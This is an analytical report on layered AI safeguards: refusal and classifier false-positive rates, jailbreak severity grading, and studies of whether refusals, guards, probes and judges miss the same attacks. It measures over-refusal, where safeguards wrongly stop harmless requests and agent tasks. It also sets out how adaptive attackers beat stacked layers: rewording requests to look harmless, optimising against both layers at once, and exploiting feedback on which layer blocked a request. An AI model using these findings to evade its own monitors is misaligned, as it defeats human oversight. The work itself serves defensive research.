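Even small error rates matter for agents, because false alarms add up over a long task. If alarms are independent and a single one ends the task, a 0.38% chance per call would stop 53% of harmless 200-call tasks, and a 0.05% chance would stop about 10%. In practice, false alarms cluster in certain subjects, so an agent building a shopping website would rarely trigger a weapons classifier. But a coding agent constantly handles material that resembles cyberattacks, and we can't infer from the figures for weapons classifiers how often Fable 5's wider cybersecurity margin interrupts it.

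Trained refusals need no extra computation when the model runs, but they also produce false positives. The four small open models that Zhang and colleagues tested refused between 1% and 16% of harmless requests in plain text. These rates can't be compared with the 0.05% above, because the researchers wrote the harmless requests to match the topics of harmful ones, and ordinary traffic contains few requests like that.

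Scale AI's *Fortress* uses the same kind of pairing for larger models. Experts wrote more than 1,000 adversarial prompts on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and financial crime, each with a harmless counterpart. *Fortress* scores each model separately on how much dangerous help it gives and how often it refuses the harmless prompts, so a developer can't improve both scores just by making the model more cautious.

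When a classifier wrongly blocks a request, the provider has more ways to limit the effect on the user than when the model wrongly refuses. It can send the request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, or relax the classifier's threshold for a verified customer. Trained refusals are harder to adjust for one customer, although Astra's second refusal boundary allows some adjustment.

### Grading how bad a jailbreak is

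During the standoff, Anthropic and the government had no common way to describe how serious the bypass was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. It adds up scores on four axes:

- **Capability gain** measures how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools that already exist.
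- **Breadth** measures how many different targets or kinds of attack the same technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** measures how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the result is CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets a minimum rating. Anthropic can raise that rating, for instance if the weakness will take a long time to fix, but can't lower it. For the most severe jailbreaks, the company has promised to start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity.

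The same jailbreak can become less severe over time as existing tools improve. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover the flaw before then would have been serious. Today every scanner detects it, so the jailbreak would add no capability.

The Frontier Model Forum's draft of November 2026 is very similar but uses scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains that the first two scores measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. Capability gain limits how high or low the final rating can go. It scores three if the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards. Scope scores three if the technique works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. Kumari's *Explained* says the Forum will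 try the draft on different jailbreaks before refining it.

Suppose two hypothetical jailbreaks are posted online, and a novice could use either. The first gets the model to stop refusing, but the classifiers still block everything dangerous, so the attacker gets only general information. The second gets past both layers, and the agent finds new vulnerabilities and writes malware as capably as an unguarded model would.

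| Rating | Refusal-only bypass | Full bypass |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain (Forum) | 0 | 3 |
| Capability scope (Forum) | 0 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment (Forum) | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery (Forum) | 3 | 3 |
| Overall (Forum) | Lowest, because there is no capability gain | Critical |
| Overall (Anthropic) | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The CJS-4 rating matches one of Anthropic's own examples. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that the company gives this rating to a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks.

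Neither scale would have settled the argument in June, because the two sides disagreed about capability gain, which matters most on both scales. Anthropic's account of the Amazon bypass implies no capability gain and therefore a rating of CJS-0, while officials believed the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities. CNAS proposes similar axes but wants US government agencies to reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other models and grade it, which would at least give both sides the same evidence. Resilient Cyber also objects to companies controlling the scale that rates their own products. It adds that an identical jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent with access to live infrastructure than in a customer-service chatbot, a difference that Anthropic's four axes leave out.

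Grading a refusal-only bypass as zero makes sense for deciding what to repair first, but it could lead a provider to leave known weaknesses in its refusals unrepaired. An attacker who later gets past the classifiers could then use those weaknesses to complete a full bypass. Anthropic's draft partly addresses this by letting the company raise a jailbreak's grade if it becomes materially more dangerous in combination with other unrepaired jailbreaks.

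## Do the two layers fail independently?

Developers stack safeguards so that classifiers can still block an attack that gets past a model's refusals. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains this with the Swiss cheese model from accident research, in which every layer has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. A second layer therefore adds a lot of protection only if its holes are in different places from the first layer's.

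### Counting joint failures

Suppose testers try the same 1,000 attacks on each layer separately, and each layer misses 100. If the layers fail independently, attacks that beat the refusals are no more likely than the rest to beat the classifier. The classifier would then miss 10% of the 100 attacks that beat the refusals, so 10 would beat both layers. If the layers tend to miss the same attacks, more than 10 will beat both. The table shows the counts under independence, with those for a correlation of 0.3 in brackets.

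| | Classifier misses | Classifier blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model complies | 10 (37) | 90 (63) | 100 |
| Model refuses | 90 (63) | 810 (837) | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. If the layers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the attacks, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, the share that beats both is

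$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the misses have a correlation of 0.3, both layers miss 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 = 0.037 of attacks, or 37 in 1,000. The conditional pass rate, which is the share of attacks getting past one layer that also get past the other, is then 37%, compared with 10% if the layers failed independently.

The second layer stops 63 of the 100 attacks that beat the first, so correlated layers can be well worth having. But the correlation matters against an attacker who keeps trying. Over 100 tries, each drawn at random from the same mix of attacks, the chance that at least one beats both layers is 98%, compared with 63% if the layers failed independently. Testing each layer separately wouldn't reveal the correlation, because each layer misses 100 attacks in both cases.

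### Half the table is usually missing

Most published tests report how many of the attacks that beat the refusals also get past the classifiers, which fills only the top row. For example, Anthropic's classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, so they missed about 5% of the attacks that beat the refusals. Anthropic didn't report how many of the 14% of attacks that the model refused would have got past the classifiers. The correlation between the layers' failures could therefore be anywhere from about −0.85, if all of them would have, to about +0.09, if none would have. At −0.85, each layer would have stopped most of the attacks that the other missed. OpenAI's CyberGym comparison has the same gap.

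A developer who only wants to know how much the classifiers add can use the top row alone. The bottom row shows whether the refusals catch anything the classifiers miss. Predicting what happens when one layer changes requires both rows.

*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measured all four cells, though with plain harmful requests instead of jailbreaks. Karne took 647 requests from three public test sets and used language models to write indirect, direct and blunt versions of each that asked for the same thing. Karne gave every version to Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, eight times and counted a request as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 12 of the blunt requests and 340 of the indirect ones.

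Karne then ran seven classifiers on the same requests. Four were text guards that any developer can download, and three read Gemma's activations. Karne set each one to flag 1% of harmless WildChat prompts. The table covers the 647 indirect requests. The last three columns are approximate because they are calculated from Karne's rounded detection rates.

| Classifier | Missed, of requests the model answered | Missed, of requests the model refused | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses | Correlation |
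|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 45% | 37% | 140 | 153 | 0.08 |
| WildGuard | 53% | 37% | 154 | 180 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3Guard | 74% | 45% | 205 | 252 | 0.30 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 74% | 291 | 326 | 0.31 |
| Latent Guard (activations) | 76% | 34% | 191 | 258 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe (activations) | 79% | 33% | 194 | 269 | 0.46 |
| Attention probe (activations) | 78% | 29% | 186 | 265 | 0.49 |

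All seven classifiers did worse on the requests that the model answered, which are the only ones where a classifier is needed. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the requests the model refused and 4% of those the model answered. The best classifier, gpt-oss-safeguard, came close to failing independently of the model here, but on the direct versions it caught 78% of the refused requests and only 39% of the answered ones.

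The three classifiers that read activations had the highest correlations with the refusals. This makes sense, because they read the internals of the same model that failed to refuse. Karne trained the two probes on only 3,000 prompts, so the result may not hold for the much better-trained probes that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Neither company has published the comparison that would show whether it does.

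Karne's grading makes it unlikely that the model is just answering milder requests that the classifiers rightly ignore. Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. For 86% of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful, judged against the original request. When Karne pooled the four text guards, they also caught refused requests more often than answered ones in every category of harm. The pattern was similar with a second model, Qwen3-32B, except that gpt-oss-safeguard caught answered and refused requests about equally often.

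The correlation also depends on which requests testers include. Combining all three wordings raises WildGuard's correlation with the refusals from 0.16 to about 0.38, because both layers catch blunt requests more easily than indirect ones. A correlation measured on one test set therefore won't necessarily hold for a product's real traffic.

### Why the layers miss the same requests

Karne traces much of the overlap to the model and the guards both treating blunt wording as a sign of harm. When a request becomes less blunt, similar internal signals of harm weaken in the model and the guard. To test whether bluntness affects the guard's decision, Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect requests to Qwen3Guard's activations, without changing the text. The guard had flagged 26% of the indirect requests that the model answered, and with this change it flagged all of them.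 Using a difference calculated only from harmless requests raised the figure to 96%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

Different organisations built Gemma and the four text guards, so training two layers separately does not ensure that they fail independently. A provider's own layers usually have more in common. Anthropic trains its text classifiers from smaller Claude models, and its probes read the guarded model itself. A company's policies also determine what both layers are meant to stop, so if the policies omit a kind of harm, neither layer is trained to catch it. Both layers' training data can also lack the same kinds of material. Refusals trained on chat failed in browsers, guards trained on chat failed on records of agent runs, and some ciphers and foreign scripts cause problems for both layers.

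A correlation can also arise without any shared flaw, simply because some attacks are harder to recognise than others. Suppose 270 of the 1,000 attacks are hard to recognise, and each layer independently misses 37% of those and none of the rest. Each layer then misses about 100 attacks in total, but the number that beat both is

$$270 \times 0.37 \times 0.37 \approx 37$$

This is the same result as a correlation of 0.3, even though the layers have no influence on each other.

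Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to separate the two explanations. They put seven safeguards, one at a time, around Vicuna 7B, an open model from 2023, and ran a fresh automated attack against each using the same 100 harmful requests. The safeguards often failed on the same requests. But two attacks on the unprotected model also tended to succeed on the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher correlation. Accounting for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the average correlation among the six weaker safeguards. With Llama 2 7B, which refuses more readily, it removed only 34%.

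The two explanations call for different fixes, so the difference matters to a developer, though not to an attacker. Retraining can fix a shared flaw. But if some requests really are hard to judge from the text, the developer needs a layer with different information, such as the agent's earlier actions or the user's identity.

The guard's sensitivity to wording seems at least partly fixable. After Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on harmful requests in all three wordings, it caught 98% of new indirect harmful requests that the model answered, up from 24%. However, it also flagged 16% of harmless requests in indirect wording, because it had learned to associate indirect wording with harm. When Karne added harmless requests in all three wordings to the training data, the guard caught 89% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged about 1% of the harmless ones.

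Karne then tried to reduce false positives with a common method, adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, which came from a test of excessive refusal. The guard's earlier gains on 24 outside tests disappeared, apparently because it had learned to classify indirect wording as harmless. A developer who responds to complaints about false positives this way could therefore make a classifier's failures overlap more with those of the trained refusals without noticing.

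### Why one layer can catch what the other misses

In its account of biology safety for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it used separate training to "decorrelate" its safeguards. It doesn't report a correlation that would show whether this worked. Still, there are good reasons to expect some independence, especially for jailbreaks that add a lot of text around a request.

Text that gets a model to comply can also make a classifier more likely to flag the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from their automated attacks and sent them to Vicuna without safeguards, which gave harmful answers to 73.5% of them. A guard model with 8 billion weights then checked the same prompts and replies. It let 14 of the 800 through, and about 11 of those had harmful answers. If the two layers failed independently, the expected number would be about 10. Fourteen cases are too few to measure the correlation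 well, but the guard plainly didn't share most of Vicuna's weaknesses. The attacks built their prompts from stock framing text, and the guard flagged the results as jailbreaks.

In *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that nearly every published attack they tried could be detected by at least one safety filter. This is good evidence that attacks designed to beat refusals often fail against filters, but it slightly overstates how well filters work in practice. A developer would have to run all of the filters, and accept all of their false positives, to get the same coverage.

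Research on models' internals suggests a reason for this separation. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) measured one internal feature that helps trigger refusals. Six quite different kinds of jailbreak all weakened it, by up to 83%, and removing it was enough to disable refusal in the four models examined. A jailbreak can therefore switch off a refusal without making the request look harmless. Karne cites earlier work in which jailbreak wrappers suppressed refusal while the model's internal signal of harm often stayed high, so an activation classifier trained on that signal could still catch the request. Persuasive rewording, however, could weaken both refusal and the harm signal.

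The gap between the two signals also depends on the model. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) studied languages with little training data, where models often fail to refuse. Its classifier labelled the prompt as harmful in 67.8% of the errors on a Qwen model, but in only 6.3% of those on a Gemma model. A detector using this signal could therefore have caught a much larger share of the errors on the Qwen model.

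The two layers can also have different inputs. An output classifier reads the reply, which the model hadn't yet written when it decided to comply, and a check on an agent's commands reads the action itself. An innocent-sounding request may still lead to a suspicious command. This advantage shrinks if the classifier checks only the prompt, as Karne's text guards did.

### Detectors that complement each other

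There is more evidence on whether detectors complement one another than on whether they complement refusals. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores from a probe and two text classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers. The two text classifiers' scores correlated more with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger text classifier's, although all three were trained on similar data. Averaging the probe's scores with the larger text classifier's stopped more attacks than using either alone. It also did better than combining the two text classifiers, and it takes less compute.

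The team chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used for testing, which usually inflates results. The effect was probably small here, because equal weights worked almost as well as the best ones. The team had also filtered out exchanges where the model refused. This limit is more important, because a probe can complement a text classifier and still overlap heavily with the refusals, as Karne's probes did.

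Karne found much less benefit from combining detectors. In 15 of 21 pairs, both detectors missed the same requests more often than they would if their failures were independent. The best pair reduced missed requests from 153 to 108 out of 344, but false positives on harmless prompts rose from 1% to 1.8%. One detector in that pair missed 116 on its own at the same 1.8% rate, so most of the apparent gain came from a stricter threshold. When Karne held false positives at 1%, no pair in which either detector could block a request on its own did better than the best single detector.

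*Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains, but also more refusals of harmless prompts. It tests diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply at once instead of writing from left to right. One detector read activations from the prompt, and the other read activations at the reply's still-empty positions. The table gives averages over nine kinds of attack on the model LLaDA 8B, and refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

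| Safeguard | Attack success rate | Harmless XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.29% | 12.22% |
| Prompt detector | 11.27% | 12.22% |
| Either detector can block | 3.74% | 20.00% |
| One decision from a combined score | 3.31% | 15.56% |

The detectors had different weaknesses. Against one attack designed for diffusion models, 63% of attempts got past the prompt detector and 6% got past the reply detector. Against another attack, the figures were 2% and 30%. Letting either detector block catches attacks that one of them misses, but it also blocks every harmless prompt that either one flags by mistake. Combining their scores caught more attacks with fewer false positives, because a slightly raised score from one detector wasn't enough to block a prompt that the other scored as safe.

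On a second diffusion model, Dream 7B, letting either detector block attacks reduced their success rate only from 20.33% to 15.57%. Ordinary language models have no empty reply positions to read, so the specific method doesn't carry over to most agents.

The most relevant comparison for agents is *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), which tested checks on proposed tool calls. The test set contained 560 actions that a harness should block. One check was a list of 174 fixed text patterns, and the others were language models acting as judges.

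| Pair of checks | Missed by each | Joint misses if independent | Actual joint misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 8 | 7 |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 6 | 29 |

Two judges missed almost five times as many actions together as they would have if their misses were independent, and using judges from different companies helped little. The rules and the judge came much closer to independence, although Yang had too few joint misses to prove it. Trained refusals also depend on a language model's reading of a request, so they may share misses with a model-based classifier, as the two judges did with each other. Yang didn't test refusals, so this is only a guess.

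Independence alone doesn't make a layer useful. The rules missed 53% of a separate set of cloud-computing actions, which they weren't written for. Extra rules then cut the rule layer's overall miss rate by a fifth, but these new rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. A developer who measured only the rule layer would have seen an improvement, even though the whole system was no safer.

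### When the attacker looks for the overlap

Most people who misuse an agent casually don't adapt their wording to both layers, so a test on realistic requests can estimate how often both layers will fail against them. An adaptive attacker, however, searches for attacks that beat both layers, shown in the top-left cell of the table. If they find one of those 10, they can reuse it, and it doesn't matter that the other 990 fail. The universal jailbreaks that experts found in whole systems are examples of such attacks.

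Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show how much a second layer's value can depend on the attacker. They ran two automated attacks on Vicuna, with and without the guard that had let through only 14 of the 800 prompts. Each rate comes from 300 attempts.

| Attacker | Success without the guard | Success with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Search that recombines stock text | 74% | 3% |
| Language model that rewrites the request | 22% | 19% |

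The guard stopped nearly everything from the first attacker but made little difference against the second. The prompts differed between the runs, so 19% divided by 22% isn't an exact conditional pass rate, but the contrast is too large to dismiss. The second attacker also used only about a thirtieth as many candidate prompts. It rewrote requests so that the guard classified them as harmless, and Karne found that this kind of change weakens refusals and classifiers together.

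A high block rate can be misleading for the same reason. On Llama 2, one of Alotaibi and Ahmed's probes blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but most of those wouldn't have worked anyway, so the model gave harmful answers almost as often with the probe as without it.

Testing safeguards separately also made combinations of them look safer than they were. One pair that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, a probe and a system prompt that encouraged Vicuna to refuse, resembles the two layers of an agent. In separate tests, both safeguards failed on about 67% of the requests. When the attack targeted them together, it succeeded on 76%, so the pair did no better than the stronger safeguard alone. Vicuna's refusals are weak by current standards, so the size of the effect may not carry over to commercial models, but attackers should still be able to optimise against both layers at once.

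*STACK* (2025), the study behind McKenzie and colleagues' open set of safeguards, found that attackers can defeat stacked safeguards by working through them one at a time. This is much easier if the attacker can tell which layer blocked a request, as the UK AI Security Institute's testers could. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and the layers are independent, that feedback cuts the search from about 100 tries to 20, provided the bypasses for each layer still work when combined. With a correlation of 0.3, the search takes only about 27 tries even without feedback, so feedback saves little. Hiding which layer blocked a request therefore helps most when the layers are independent, and a provider that makes its layers more independent can lose much of the benefit by revealing this information.

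Many products reveal at least some of this, for example by switching to a weaker model when a classifier fires. A provider could give the same vague error in every case, but that would make it harder for honest users to work out what went wrong. This is a bigger problem for agents than for chatbots, because a developer whose agent stops on step 40 needs to know whether to change the instructions, the tools or the type of account.

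Combining detectors into a single score, as Anthropic does with its probe and exchange classifier, hides which one was triggered. Refusals are harder to hide because the user usually sees the model's reply.
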